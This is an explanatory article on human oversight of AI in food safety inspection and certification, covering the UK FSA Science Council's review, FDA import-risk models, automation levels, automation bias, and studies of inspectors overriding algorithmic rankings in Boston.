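# Human oversight of AI in food safety inspection and certification

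## Who decides in food inspection and certification, and what oversight means

Food safety inspection means checking food, and the places that make it, for anything that could harm the people who eat it. Producers do much of this checking themselves. Public authorities also carry out official controls, which are the inspections and other checks they use to enforce food law. Private auditors provide certification, which supermarkets and other large buyers commonly require from their suppliers. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in all of this work, mostly as software that ranks, reads or photographs something before a person looks at it. Expectations for AI are high. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Food Safety and Authenticity*, a review for Britain's Food Standards Agency (FSA) by its Science Council, covers prospects from real-time hazard detection to automated document checks.

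Regulators mostly say that a human must stay in charge, and the European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Human oversight means that a person can understand, question, overrule and stop an AI system, and has the authority and time to do so. The oversight required depends on the decision, and a single packet of food involves many decisions.

### From abattoir to shelf

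Countries differ in how they divide decisions about a food product. For a chilled chicken curry sold as a supermarket ready meal, Britain and the European Union divide them roughly as follows.

At a poultry abattoir, an official veterinarian, who acts for the public authority and not for the plant, decides whether the flock may be slaughtered and whether the carcasses are fit for people to eat. No vet can look at every bird, so official assistants do most of the inspecting, in some plants together with trained company staff. The vet is responsible for the decision.

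The pepper in the sauce arrives by sea. A port officer checks the papers, and for some consignments also opens the container, compares the goods with the papers and sends samples to a laboratory. The officer can release the pepper, hold it, send it back or have it destroyed. But the choice of which containers to open comes first, and it determines what happens to most of them. At a typical port of entry in the United States, a few inspectors have to pick the right five to seven containers a day, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Food Safety*, a report for the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) (van Meer, van der Velden and Takeuchi, 2025).

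At the factory, the business decides. It uses HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points), a method for identifying hazards and controlling them at defined steps. For a curry, those steps would probably include cooking, chilling and metal detection. Each step has a limit, such as a minimum temperature at the centre of the food. When a batch misses the limit, somebody at the factory decides whether to cook it again or throw it away. Somebody also has to write the plan that sets out these steps and limits. This happens far less often than decisions about batches but matters more, because nobody checks for a hazard that the plan leaves out.

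Two outsiders then judge the factory as a whole. A public inspector decides whether it complies with the law, and can order improvements, detain food or stop production. The other outsider is an auditor from a certification body, an independent organisation that audits businesses against a standard and decides whether to certify them. The auditor reads the records, inspects the factory floor and writes up any failings. A colleague who took no part in the audit usually decides whether to certify the factory. Losing the certificate is not a legal penalty, but the factory may lose its biggest customer as a result. The supermarket keeps the curry cold under its own HACCP plan, and another public inspector checks the supermarket.

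A decision on a carcass takes a fraction of a second and happens thousands of times a day, while a certificate may stand for a year. A rule that a human must decide is therefore much harder to follow for carcasses than for certificates.

### How much of the AI is in use

Most published research on AI in food safety concerns laboratories. Van der Velden, van Meer and Takeuchi screened 783 papers and kept 133 that apply AI to food safety. (Food Safety Magazine's *FAO Report Highlights Needs for Responsible AI Adoption in Food Safety Fields* (2025) gives 141, but the report's own text and subtotals come to 133.) They sort the papers into three areas of use. Scientific advice, which includes laboratory testing and risk assessment, accounts for 115. Food authorities' everyday work, such as ranking premises or spotting outbreaks, accounts for 11. Inspection and border control accounts for seven,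 about one paper in twenty.

*FAO, Wageningen Researchers Review Broad Range of AI Food Safety Applications* (Food Safety Magazine, 2026) describes a second review, published in *npj Science of Food*, that covers 161 papers. The review groups them by hazard, with 56 on microbes, 40 on chemicals, 27 on fraud, nine on outbreaks and 29 on other topics, including border inspection. It should not count as independent confirmation of the first review, because researchers from the same two institutions, FAO and Wageningen Food Safety Research, produced both. Both searches stop in April 2024, so neither review offers much on the language models that offices and factories have adopted since.

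A published paper also doesn't show that anyone uses the system. The case studies that five national agencies wrote for the FAO report are better evidence of use, though FAO has not necessarily tested or validated them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in using AI for inspection. Its models estimate the probability that a shipment breaks the rules on microbes or chemicals, and the microbiology model uses more than ten years of import records. The FDA first tests each model on historical data. It then runs the model over all active foreign supply chains, sets the predictions aside while inspectors sample as usual, and compares the predictions with the sampling results. The FDA gives field staff a model only if it beats the existing baseline, and staff remain free to ignore it.

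The FDA reports that in the last quarter of 2024 it found 184 violating samples mainly on a model's recommendation, covering 47 million kg of food. Its estimate that this spared 9.4 million people from harm deserves little weight because it assumes 500 g servings and illness in one in ten people who eat the food, and ordinary sampling might have caught some of those shipments anyway. It is more telling that inspectors had never sampled 35 percent of the supply chains the models flagged.

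The other agencies use AI further from the point of decision:

- The FSA's Signals system collects food alerts from around the world every day and sorts them by product and hazard. A run of alerts about *Listeria* in enoki mushrooms led the agency to test imports, and it found high levels. The FSA also has a language model turn its 40,000 laboratory reports a year into tables.
- Italy's Istituto Zooprofilattico Sperimentale built a model to tell from a bacterium's genes which food it came from. Accuracy fell sharply on Italian samples, so the institute cut the question down to "meat or not meat" and reached 85 percent. Its national reference laboratory can now use that version.
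- Singapore's food agency has built language tools with Nanyang Technological University that gather safety news and research on pathogens; the report files them under proof of concept.
- Ireland's food safety authority scans for emerging risks with AI and has specialists validate the output. It tries new tools in isolation from live operations first.

In all five accounts, AI is used for decision support, meaning its output informs a decision that a person then makes. None of them describes software that condemns a carcass, refuses a shipment or closes a factory.

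Less is known about AI use inside food businesses. The *npj* review found few peer-reviewed studies there, perhaps because companies keep such work to themselves. *Insights on Artificial Intelligence Use in Food Safety* (Ferguson, 2026) reports a trade-magazine survey of 141 respondents, 41 percent of whom said their organisation uses AI in food safety or manufacturing. Several who answered "no" then described using it personally. The tools are mostly general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the tasks include drafting HACCP plans and audit questions. One respondent treats the AI as a member of the HACCP team, "In fact, the only member." The sample is small and probably skewed towards people interested in the subject, and Ferguson discloses that an AI program drafted the column. If the answers are roughly right, AI is already used to write safety plans, which every later check depends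 on. It has been introduced there with much less scrutiny than in the FDA's three rounds of testing.

### Ten levels and one chicken camera

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) provided the standard vocabulary for sharing work between people and machines in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Their scale runs from 1, where the person does everything, to 10, where the computer does everything. On a poultry line, for example, software could check camera images for signs of disease, and a mechanical arm could take birds off the line.

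| Level | What the computer does | On the chicken line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | An inspector examines each bird unaided |
| 2 | Offers every option | The screen shows the bird and all the possible verdicts: pass, trim, condemn |
| 3 | Narrows the options | The screen drops "pass" and leaves the other two |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends "condemn"; the inspector decides and removes the bird |
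| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The inspector presses a button and the arm removes the bird |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | The arm removes the bird after two seconds unless the inspector stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then reports | The arm removes the bird and a notice appears on the screen |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | The inspector learns of it only by opening the log |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it so decides | The inspector learns only of the cases that the software selects |
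| 10 | Acts alone | The inspector has no part in it |

Policy documents tend to use broader categories. Human-in-the-loop means that no decision takes effect until a person has made or approved it, which covers levels up to 5. Supervision with power to intervene covers level 6, and also level 7 if the inspector can still retrieve the bird. Full automation begins around level 8, where an inspector who checks could find out what happened, but usually too late to change it.

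A single number can't show, though, that a designer may automate some functions more than others. Parasuraman and colleagues separate four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The chicken camera may take the pictures and score them with no human help while the inspector still gives the verdict. This counts as human-in-the-loop, but the inspector now works from what the camera captured and the software selected.

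The birds that the camera does not flag pose a worse problem. Suppose an inspector confirms every flagged bird by hand and the rest go straight to packing. The line then runs at level 5 for the few flagged birds and close to level 10 for the thousands of others, so no person inspects a diseased bird that the software misses. The FDA's port models raise a milder version of the problem, since they flag about 17 percent of active supply chains and the agency wants to concentrate its inspectors there. Field staff can still pick an unflagged container, but they have less reason to.

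### The errors, and what they do to the person

Three quantities determine how much a missed bird matters. Sensitivity is the share of defective or diseased items that an inspector or system detects. A camera that flags 90 of 100 diseased birds has a sensitivity of 90 percent. Specificity is the share of sound items that the inspector or system passes, so a camera that passes 95 of 100 healthy birds has a specificity of 95 percent. Prevalence is the share of all inspected items that are actually defective or diseased. If one bird in a hundred is diseased, prevalence is 1 percent.

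With those invented figures, 100 of every 10,000 birds are diseased, and the camera flags 90 of them and misses ten. It also wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 healthy birds. The inspector therefore sees 585 flagged birds, of which only about 15 percent are diseased. If prevalence fell to one in a thousand, the same camera would flag nine diseased birds and about 500 healthy ones. An inspector who has just cleared fifty healthy birds in a row is poorly prepared to catch the next diseased one.

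The same arithmetic makes overall accuracy a weak measure. At a prevalence of 1 percent, a camera that passes every bird is 99 percent accurate. According to Food Safety Magazine, the *npj* reviewers raise this problem with food data, because few samples exceed the legal limits and models trained on such data can do well on safe food but badly on the rare unsafe item. The 70 to 92 percent accuracy that the FDA reports for its models is hard to interpret by itself for the same reason. The FDA weighs sensitivity against specificity when it sets the score above which a model flags a shipment, and its staff can set that threshold by hand according to the hazard and the inspectors available. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding, before any officer sees a container, how many violations to let through.

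Machines also change the people who work with them. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, as when an inspector passes a bird with a visible abscess because the screen shows green. Over-reliance is broader and means accepting AI output more often than its accuracy justifies, whether by following wrong advice or by no longer checking. A quality manager who signs the twentieth AI-drafted HACCP plan unread, because the first nineteen were fine, is over-relying even if the twentieth is fine too. Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken over part of it. For example, a meat inspector who has spent three years confirming flags may no longer be able to find an abscess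 when the camera fails.

Some people in the food trade who responded to Ferguson's survey fear that staff will lose their critical thinking, or will not know how to do key tasks by hand when the tools are down. These are opinions, and the survey did not measure anyone's skill. Better evidence comes from measurements in aviation security and medicine.

### Four conditions for real oversight

An inspector can approve every decision on screen without overseeing any of them. Approval counts as oversight only if four conditions all hold.

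The overseer must be able to see the relevant evidence. A port officer who receives only a risk score has no grounds for following or ignoring it. The FDA chose classical machine learning over deep learning partly for this reason. Its microbiology model comes with values that show how strongly each factor, such as a firm's years in business, pushed a prediction up or down. These values explain the score, but getting evidence about the food itself requires opening the container and often laboratory testing.

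The overseer also needs the skill to judge that evidence, because a signature from someone who lacks it adds no check on the plan. One of Ferguson's respondents describes companies where AI does the hazard analysis and the staff "does not understand the subject or why the controls are established".

Of the conditions for oversight, time is the one organisations most easily promise and then fail to provide. On a line carrying 140 birds a minute, an inspector has less than half a second for each bird. Checking paperwork also takes time. The software that reads the FSA's 40,000 yearly reports has to tell "No milk protein was detected" from "Milk protein was detected", and a mistake could be fatal for someone with a milk allergy. At five minutes per report, checking them all against the originals would take over 3,300 hours a year, or about two people working full-time. An agency can reasonably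 check a sample instead, provided it knows how often the software confuses the two statements.

Last, the overseer must have the authority to overrule the AI. An override, a decision to depart from the AI's recommendation, has to take effect, and the consequences for the person making it must not be so severe that nobody tries. An official veterinarian has legal authority to condemn a bird. A junior technician who thinks an AI-drafted cooking limit is too low may have no such authority, and may be under pressure from a production manager to release the batch by four o'clock.

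## The UK Science Council's review: AI as co-worker or as replacement

The FSA's Science Council, a group of independent expert advisers, published the agency's first formal examination of AI in the food system in October 2025. The council concluded that AI may help people make safety decisions but must not make those decisions itself. That is sensible for many decisions but, taken literally, wrong for some that simple machines have made safely for decades.

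### A day of discussion

The evidence comes mainly from a workshop in London on 9 June 2025. The FSA Science Council reports that 43 people attended, from food businesses, regulators, assurance providers, universities and technology companies. They discussed four invented but realistic cases: a manufacturer that uses AI to assess the safety of its products, AI that assembles evidence for certification audits, cameras used to detect disease in abattoirs, and software that reads import documents at ports. Each participant joined two 75-minute discussions on different cases. The sessions ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they heard but not reveal who said it. The project team then sorted the notes by question, looked for themes common to several cases, and read the notes alongside research and policy papers.

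The FSA Science Council's published list of participants has 42 names, including 15 from the FSA or the council itself. The list includes people from Nestlé, Aldi, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, but nobody from a local authority, a port health authority or a veterinary service, although two of the four cases concern inspection in abattoirs and ports. The project's chair, Simon Pearson, declared that he is a director of two companies that use AI in farming, but the FSA did not think this should prevent him from taking part. The report is advice from the council and does not necessarily represent the FSA's view.

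A workshop like this is good at identifying what could go wrong. A technical manager who has been through many audits knows how a weak factory behaves when an inspector arrives, which a laboratory study of AI would probably miss. But the workshop did not measure any AI system's mistakes, and the report doesn't say how many participants held any particular view. The FSA Science Council's wording sometimes obscures these limits. It writes that the port case "demonstrated" that AI could not do its job without shared data, but the port was hypothetical. The warnings are best read as predictions by people who know the food industry well.

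### What the council wants people to keep

Participants repeatedly asked for a human in the loop. They described AI as a supporting tool, such as a co-worker, that should not replace human oversight of critical decisions. The FSA Science Council bases its advice to food businesses on this idea. It advises that people should make every safety-critical decision and be able to explain and trace it afterwards. A named, competent person should own each process that keeps food safe. That person may give tasks to an AI, provided somebody has validated the AI and documented the process, and regularly checks that it still works. The system's logs should distinguish what the AI produced from what a person decided.

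The logs matter partly for legal reasons. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, a business accused of a food safety offence has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid it. A factory that can't show who released a batch, or why, would struggle to prove that.

The FSA Science Council says a business cannot transfer its accountability to an algorithm. Paul Armstrong, a commercial lawyer at Walker Morris, told the trade magazine New Food that a business that relies on AI to meet its food safety obligations stays liable when the AI gets something wrong. A contract might give the business a claim against the supplier. The council wants such contracts to specify who validates the system and who updates it, because many of the available tools come from other industries.

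The council also cites a warning from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, that autonomous AI could leave gaps where nobody is liable for harm. In food law, the due diligence defence could create such a gap. A court might acquit a business that had chosen and checked its AI carefully, even if the AI's mistake had made somebody ill.

Knowing who is liable also doesn't show whether anyone exercised judgement. A company is liable for a wrong label whether its technical manager studied the recipe for an hour or signed without looking.

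The review ends with six recommendations, although in the FSA Science Council's *Terms of Reference and Workshop for AI in Food Production Project* (2025) the council had said that it would not propose solutions or policy options. The FSA Science Council asks the FSA to:

- publish guidance telling food businesses that AI may only support decisions and that people remain accountable
- monitor how businesses adopt AI and what effects it has
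- promote reliable data and common standards without putting small firms at a disadvantage
- support test standards for AI and an industry-led code of practice
- work with other regulators in Britain and abroad
- press for research on how people in food businesses behave when they use AI, including over-reliance

The review does not ask for new legislation, because participants broadly agreed that existing food law was adequate for current AI. They were more divided over standards than the fourth recommendation suggests. When discussing AI-written risk assessments, they could not agree whether new standards were necessary, and according to the notes, unnecessary ones could hamper innovation.

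### Safety plans written by AI

The workshop's first case was about those risk assessments. Before selling a product with many ingredients, a manufacturer has to write a safety plan and get the label right. The information it needs is scattered across toxicology papers, shelf-life tests, incident records and legal limits. In the scenario the FSA Science Council sent participants, the manufacturer uses several AI systems for the early stages. A language model reads regulations and scientific papers. A knowledge graph, a map of how things are related, links ingredients to allergens and known risks. Other software combines recipes and batch records with written reports, and flags hazards that might arise from unusual combinations of ingredients.

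Participants first discussed how the FSA could be sure that such systems had found the right data and interpreted it correctly. The FSA Science Council recorded two kinds of reply. One was that AI should be treated like any other tool in food safety, with the same safeguards, and judged by its results. If an inspector noticed that things had got worse, the business would have to explain why. AI could also take over routine checks, leaving people free to investigate the causes of failures. The other was that people might stop checking. One participant said that AI gives an answer and "lulls into false sense of security".

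Participants next discussed how transparent and reproducible an AI's assessment should be. One imagined a recall in which a factory tells officials that it relies on an AI-trained X-ray system, and predicted that the FSA would ask how the system had been trained. Another accepted the need for transparency but thought that reproducibility was the AI company's problem. This seems too relaxed, since the food business may have to defend the assessment a year later, when the software no longer gives the same answer. The notes suggest at least dating each assessment that uses AI.

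The hardest question was how to tell whether AI can find a new risk rather than repeat what people already know. The recorded answer is to use methods consistent with current practice to validate any risk the AI identifies. This would catch false alarms but not dangerous combinations of ingredients that the AI never flagged, and those misses are more likely to make people ill.

Participants thought that AI could improve safety controls in a well-run company. Their most useful warning was that a badly run one might use it to produce excellent-looking plans that its staff neither understand nor fully follow. Ferguson's survey, in which one respondent called AI the only member of the HACCP team, suggests that the conditions for this already exist.

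A poor food safety plan has often been a sign of a poor factory. A manager who didn't understand chilling would probably write something vague about it, and an inspector could start by checking that. But a language model will write a confident page about chilling for anyone who asks. Suppose a small curry maker's plan says that staff cool every batch to below 5°C within 90 minutes and throw away any batch that misses the limit. An inspector could read the plan and find nothing wrong, even though the factory's only probe thermometer has a flat battery and the night shift has never seen the plan.

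The problem isn't new, since companies could already buy a ready-made plan from a consultant, but AI makes such plans almost free and fits them to the factory's own recipes. An inspector can respond by spending less time on the document and more with the people who are supposed to follow it. The worker who chills the curry should know the chilling limit and be able to describe what happened the last time a batch missed it. This would change how inspectors work, even though the notes say the overall process need not fundamentally change.

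### One label, decided twice

Calling AI a co-worker leaves open how it and the person share the work. Suppose the factory that makes the chicken curry changes its curry paste supplier. The old paste contained pea protein. The new one contains soya protein, but its specification lists only "vegetable protein". British law requires food labels to highlight 14 allergens, which include soya but not peas. A technical manager has to decide whether the label must change, and no label can be printed without her approval.

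In the first version, the AI puts the two specifications side by side, highlights the changed wording, attaches the list of 14 allergens and notes that the new document doesn't give the source of the protein. It offers no conclusion. The manager sees that "vegetable protein" could mean soya, rings the supplier and corrects the label.

In the second version, the AI reads the same documents, assumes that the protein still comes from peas, and reports that the label needs no change. The report is a page long and well written, and the 22 others the manager received earlier that day were right. She signs it, and curry containing undeclared soya goes on sale.

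Both versions have a human in the loop. In the first, the AI saves the manager some searching, and she forms her own view from the evidence. In the second, the AI supplies the conclusion and she only decides whether to object. To find a reason to object, she would have to read the specifications, which the report was meant to save her from doing.

A log that separates AI output from human decisions might not reveal the problem. It would correctly record that the AI recommended no change and that a person approved the label. To be useful, it would also have to record which documents that person opened and what reason they gave.

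One way to test whether the AI is a co-worker is to ask what the manager would have done if it had reached the opposite conclusion in equally fluent prose. A manager who had formed her own view would have made the same decision, but one who had relied on the AI would probably have signed the opposite report too. In that case the AI has replaced her judgement, even though she still signs the form. A company could run this test by occasionally reversing a conclusion and checking whether anyone objects before the label is printed.

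The difference can be large. Suppose the AI gives the wrong answer for 20 labels in every 1,000, and the manager finds nine in ten of those errors when she reads the specifications. If she reads them for every label, two wrong labels reach the shops. If she signs off every label but reads the specifications for only one in ten, about 18 wrong labels reach the shops.

The first version can still fail. If the AI attaches an outdated specification, the manager forms her own view from the wrong evidence. This version is also slower, which a company that bought AI to save time may not accept. If the AI proved more accurate than the manager, that would even be an argument for letting it decide. But the company would then be relying on the AI's accuracy, so it should measure that accuracy and stop counting the manager's signature as a second check.

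A company can move from the first version to the second without choosing to. Participants in the abattoir discussion called this automation creep, in which decisions gradually pass to a machine without anyone authorising it. In the curry factory, a software update might add a suggested conclusion beneath the evidence. The managers find the suggestions usually right and stop opening the specifications. Each label now takes less time, so the company gives every manager twice as many. Even managers who want to read the specifications then don't have time.

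The FSA Science Council reports a remedy, which is to define in advance which decisions only a human can "make or validate". Including "validate" weakens the remedy, because the manager who signed the twenty-third report had formally validated it. The council also suggests that the FSA monitor how often people override or challenge AI, and whether human checking declines. Override rates are hard to interpret alone, since they fall both when the AI improves and when people stop checking its output.

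### Machines that already decide

The rule that humans make every safety-critical decision has a more basic problem, because food factories have long automated some of these decisions. In a typical dairy, milk passes through a heater and then a holding tube, where it must stay at 72°C or above for at least 15 seconds to kill harmful bacteria. A sensor measures the temperature at the end of the tube, and if the milk is too cool, a valve sends it back for reheating without human approval. At 10,000 litres an hour, about 42 litres pass the valve in 15 seconds, so requiring a person to confirm each diversion would mainly let more under-heated milk through to bottling.

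The FSA Science Council says that AI must not replace human judgement in certain places, including HACCP decision points. Pasteurisation is a textbook HACCP control point, but the automatic valve that diverts underheated milk isn't AI. It compares one measurement with one limit. People chose that limit after studying how heat kills bacteria, and engineers can check the sensor against a reference thermometer and confirm that the valve moves when it should. In a sense, humans made the decision in advance for all the milk. An AI that writes a hazard analysis has no such limit to apply. The next recipe may be unlike anything in its training data, and a software update can suddenly change its answers.

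Some AI falls between the valve and the hazard analysis. An AI-trained X-ray system can learn from images what bone or glass looks like in a pack of food, and reject packs faster than a person could. Nobody can write down its rule as a single temperature, but its job is narrow, and people can test it by putting a known piece of glass into a pack and seeing whether the machine finds it.

For a machine like this, a better rule is that AI doing a control point's job should be validated like any other control. The suggestion at the workshop that AI deserves the same safeguards as other tools is consistent with this rule. In HACCP, validation means gathering evidence that a control can deal with the hazard before relying on it. The factory would state the smallest piece of glass that the machine must find, then hide pieces of that size in packs of every product it makes, including in the corners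 and the thickest parts. If the machine found the glass in all of 300 such packs, the factory could be about 95 percent confident that the machine would miss the glass in no more than one in a hundred packs under those conditions.

Checks would continue during production. Staff might send a test pack through the machine every hour and, if the machine missed it, hold everything made since the last successful test until a competent person decided what to do with it. The machine would need to be validated again after a new recipe, a new tray or a software update. The council likewise says that validating an AI system once is not enough.

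This would be very hard to do for the curry label, because suppliers can describe an ingredient in so many ways that the dangerous description may be one nobody thought to test. A person should therefore still judge the label, while a properly validated X-ray machine can reject packs alone. Some cases will be less clear, such as a camera that checks carcasses for disease.

### Tasks that nobody does today

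Participants also heard the argument that the co-worker idea is too cautious, and that limiting AI to current tasks would be a missed opportunity. The FSA Science Council records this suggestion but not how many people agreed with it. According to the notes, AI could support kinds of oversight that the current process can't provide, and could rapidly simulate scenarios that are now difficult or impossible to explore.

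This is a fair point, and it shows a limit of the co-worker model. A technical manager can judge a label herself because people did so before AI existed. But if an AI simulates 50,000 combinations of ingredients and storage temperatures and picks out 12 as dangerous, she has no practical way to repeat the work. She can send those 12 to a laboratory, and should also send a random sample of the rest to check for hazards the AI missed. As long as the simulation only adds to the existing checks, a hazard it misses is no more likely to reach consumers than before, but the risk rises if the company uses the simulation as a reason to test less.

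### What the FSA has done since

In the same month that the council published its report, the Committee on Toxicity, which also advises the FSA, held a workshop in London on AI in chemical risk assessment. The workshop's main conclusions, reported in *Annual science update to the FSA Board* (Pierce, 2026), were close to the council's: AI should add to the work of experts and not replace them, toxicologists' knowledge must not be lost, and the technology needs rigorous validation. This agreement gives the council's view some support, but both are expert opinion given to the same agency. The committee's secretariat is starting by exploring whether AI can speed up administrative work such as preparing the minutes.

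In June 2026 Young, the FSA's new chief scientific adviser, urged the agency to keep investing in validated AI and said it should track and report its responses to the Science Council's recommendations (*Annual Science Update from FSA's Chief Scientific Adviser*, 2026).

In the September update, Pierce writes only that the FSA has "considered" all six recommendations as part of its continuing work on AI. The update doesn't specify which ones the agency has accepted or carried out. It describes plans to use AI for the FSA's own literature reviews and data analysis, but doesn't mention guidance for businesses on using AI or research on how people behave when they use it. The council had suggested the agency's Advisory Committee for Social Science as one way to get this behavioural research done. The update's account of that committee's year covers food crime, raw pet food and allergen labelling,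 but not AI.

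## Choosing which restaurants and shipments to inspect

A few years before the Science Council reported, the FSA and the technology company Cognizant built an AI tool to predict which new food businesses would do badly at their first inspection, so that officers could visit those first. During the pandemic, new businesses had registered faster than local authorities could inspect them, creating a growing backlog. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, these inspections lead to a hygiene rating from 0 to 5.

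### How the hygiene-rating tool ranks a new takeaway

The tool learns from businesses that officers have already rated. The Food Standards Agency's transparency record for the tool, *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* (2022), lists three sources of data: the agency's own ratings database, the 2011 census and the mapping company HERE. These give about 120 descriptors, including the type of business, its size and opening hours, the average rating in the local authority, and the social and economic make-up of the area.

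A program called LightGBM then looks for patterns that link these descriptors to ratings. It builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. In a simplified, invented example, every business starts at an average rating of 4.5. The first tree takes off 0.4 for takeaways. Takeaways in certain areas still do worse than predicted, so the second tree takes off another 0.3 there, and a third takes off 0.2 for places open past midnight. A new takeaway that meets all three conditions gets a predicted rating of 3.6. The real tool also estimates the probability that the business complies with the law. Officers can see the predictions for their own area as a table, map or downloadable file.

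A new business has no inspection history, so its prediction is based on similar businesses and on its neighbours, not on conditions in its own kitchen. The prediction may therefore be too low for a careful owner in a poor district or too high for a careless one in a rich district. The FSA says it considered economic bias and used software to compare the model's errors across groups.

Local authorities could choose whether to use the tool. The FSA told them never to substitute a predicted rating for an inspection or set priorities from the predictions alone. Officers were also to use what they knew about local businesses. The agency called this a human-in-the-loop approach, because a person would check the predicted rating before making any decision. But an officer who has never visited a business has little to check the prediction against. The screen shows the business's name, type, postcode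 and predicted result. The FSA's description of what officers receive does not mention the reasons for a prediction. The FSA provided a user guide but did not require training.

The FSA recognised that officers might rely on the tool too much or too little. It also warned that an officer who had seen a low prediction might judge the business more harshly on arrival. One remedy is to show the prediction only to the person who plans the visits. *Machine-learned epidemiology* (2018) describes a trial in Las Vegas and Chicago that worked this way. A system called FINDER used Google search and location data to identify restaurants that might be making people ill, and the inspectors did not know which visits FINDER had prompted.

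A pilot of the hygiene-rating tool began in April 2022, but the FSA never put it into live use. The FSA's June 2023 case study, *Developing an AI-based Proof of Concept that prioritises businesses*, attributes the decision to "multiple reasons and competing priorities". It adds that some of those involved were not ready for an AI tool and that they judged its accuracy in different ways. Cognizant had worked with local authorities to compare the model with human judgement, but neither the case study nor the transparency record gives the result or any accuracy figure. The government website also carries a copy of the FSA's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* record dated February 2024, which still has the 2022 text and doesn't mention that the agency had shelved the tool.

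### Boston's inspectors and two algorithms

Boston provides better evidence of what inspectors do with a ranking. Its inspectors were supposed to visit every restaurant at least twice a year but reached only 40 percent of them, so the choice of restaurant mattered. In February and March 2016 the city compared three ways of choosing. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) gave a first account of the results. The figures below come from a fuller account, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022).

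First, the head inspector asked all the inspectors to rank restaurants in the order they intended to visit them. A simple algorithm then ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. A random forest, a more complex algorithm that averages many decision trees, also used reviews and business details from Yelp. The city combined the top picks from all three rankings into one shuffled list for each inspector and asked inspectors to work down it. The city told them that data had helped to choose the extra restaurants, but not that an algorithm had ranked them.

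The lists contained 1,042 restaurants over four two-week periods, and inspectors visited 361 of them. The main analysis covers restaurants that at least one method ranked in its top 20. Violations carry one, two or five points depending on their seriousness. Poor refrigeration, for example, carries five.

| Ranked in the top 20 by | Restaurants | Visited | Average points found |
|---|---|---|---|
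| Inspectors only | 293 | 171 (58%) | 6.8 |
| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 28 (29%) | 11.7 |
| Random forest only | 108 | 29 (27%) | 11.8 |
| Two or more methods | 176 | 52 (30%) | 14.5 |

Inspectors were about twice as likely to visit a restaurant they had chosen themselves as one that only an algorithm had chosen, although the algorithms' picks had far more violations. Nearly all the inspectors behaved this way. The Yelp data made no measurable difference, but the study was too small to rule out an effect.

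A rough calculation shows how many points the city missed because of the departures. Inspectors made 228 visits to restaurants that only one method had chosen. If they had visited all three groups at the same rate, about 37 more of those visits would have gone to the algorithms' picks. At about five extra points each, the city would have found roughly 180 more points, a gain of about 10 percent. This assumes that the restaurants inspectors skipped were as bad as the ones they visited, which is unknown.

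When the city asked inspectors why they had departed from the list, they most often cited distance. But Glaeser and colleagues found that an unvisited algorithm pick was often closer than the restaurant the inspector went to next. The inspectors also did not do noticeably better at reaching overdue or popular restaurants, or at finding the most serious violations. The researchers tentatively think that inspectors trusted their own rules of thumb, such as that older businesses, chains and seafood restaurants are riskier. The restaurants that only inspectors picked had been open for 7.3 years on average, against 1.7 for the random forest's picks and 3.2 for the simple algorithm's. Dislike of algorithms is a less likely explanation because nobody had told the inspectors that algorithms were involved. Friendships with owners are also an unlikely explanation, since inspectors changed districts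 every two years.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the inspectors because the city asked where they intended to go, not where they expected to find the most violations. An inspector who had planned a sensible route would look like a poor forecaster. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023), the published version, is slightly less critical of the inspectors than the draft. It says they departed from the recommendations partly to serve other aims of the department, but still finds that outcomes did not improve.

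Boston later dropped the programme and went back to its old system. Some inspectors elsewhere also ignored rankings. In another department the researchers interviewed, 39 percent of 36 inspectors never used the algorithm's recommendations. All 55 departments interviewed for the published version gave inspectors considerable freedom to choose.

A more recent trial in the Chinese city of Hangzhou produced weaker results. *Leveraging AI for fine-grained food safety risk forecasting in sparse data conditions* (2026) reports that in October 2024 officials compared 100 batches of food samples chosen by people with 100 chosen with AI guidance. It says the difference in detection "may appear modest". It also suggests that officials reduced the model's detailed scores to a few simple categories, perhaps because those were easier to use. That would have discarded much of the model's precision before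 sampling began.

### When an override helps

An inspector who overrides an algorithm's choice of visits usually swaps one restaurant for another. Suppose an algorithm recommends 20 restaurants, and inspectors find violations at half of the restaurants it recommends. An inspector who follows the whole list can expect to find violations at ten. If she replaces eight of the restaurants with her own choices, and finds violations at only 30 percent of those, she can expect six from the 12 she kept and 2.4 from the eight she chose. The total is 8.4, which is 1.6 fewer than if she had followed the list.

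That calculation treats the eight restaurants she dropped as typical of the list. But she may have information about them that the model lacks. Perhaps several have closed for refurbishment, or have new managers who fixed the old problems. If only 20 percent of those eight visits would have found violations, she loses 1.6 expected finds by dropping them and gains 2.4 from their replacements. Her expected total rises to 10.8, even though the replacements she chose are no better than before. An override helps when the new visit is more likely to find a problem than the one it replaces, regardless of the list's average.

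Inspectors can also find more violations if they know the replacements well. One manager told Glaeser and colleagues that restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more inspections close to the season, when they are busiest and most likely to fall behind on hygiene. An inspector might know of three such places, each with an 80 percent chance of a violation. If she swaps in those three and keeps the other 17 visits, she can expect to find violations on 10.9 of her 20 visits. She would expect fewer if she also made five swaps out of habit.

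Counting violations can also undervalue her choices. If the algorithm's picks mostly turn up two-point violations and hers turn up five-point ones, its picks average one point per visit and hers average 1.5. Her eight swaps then gain four points in total, even though they find fewer violations.

Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) studied an algorithm that informed high-stakes decisions outside food safety. They found that people's discretion made racial and socioeconomic disparities substantially smaller than they would have been if the algorithm had decided alone. The overrides in Boston might have had a similar benefit, which a count of violations would not measure. Glaeser and colleagues reported in 2019 that both algorithms were more likely than inspectors to target restaurants serving ethnic cuisine.

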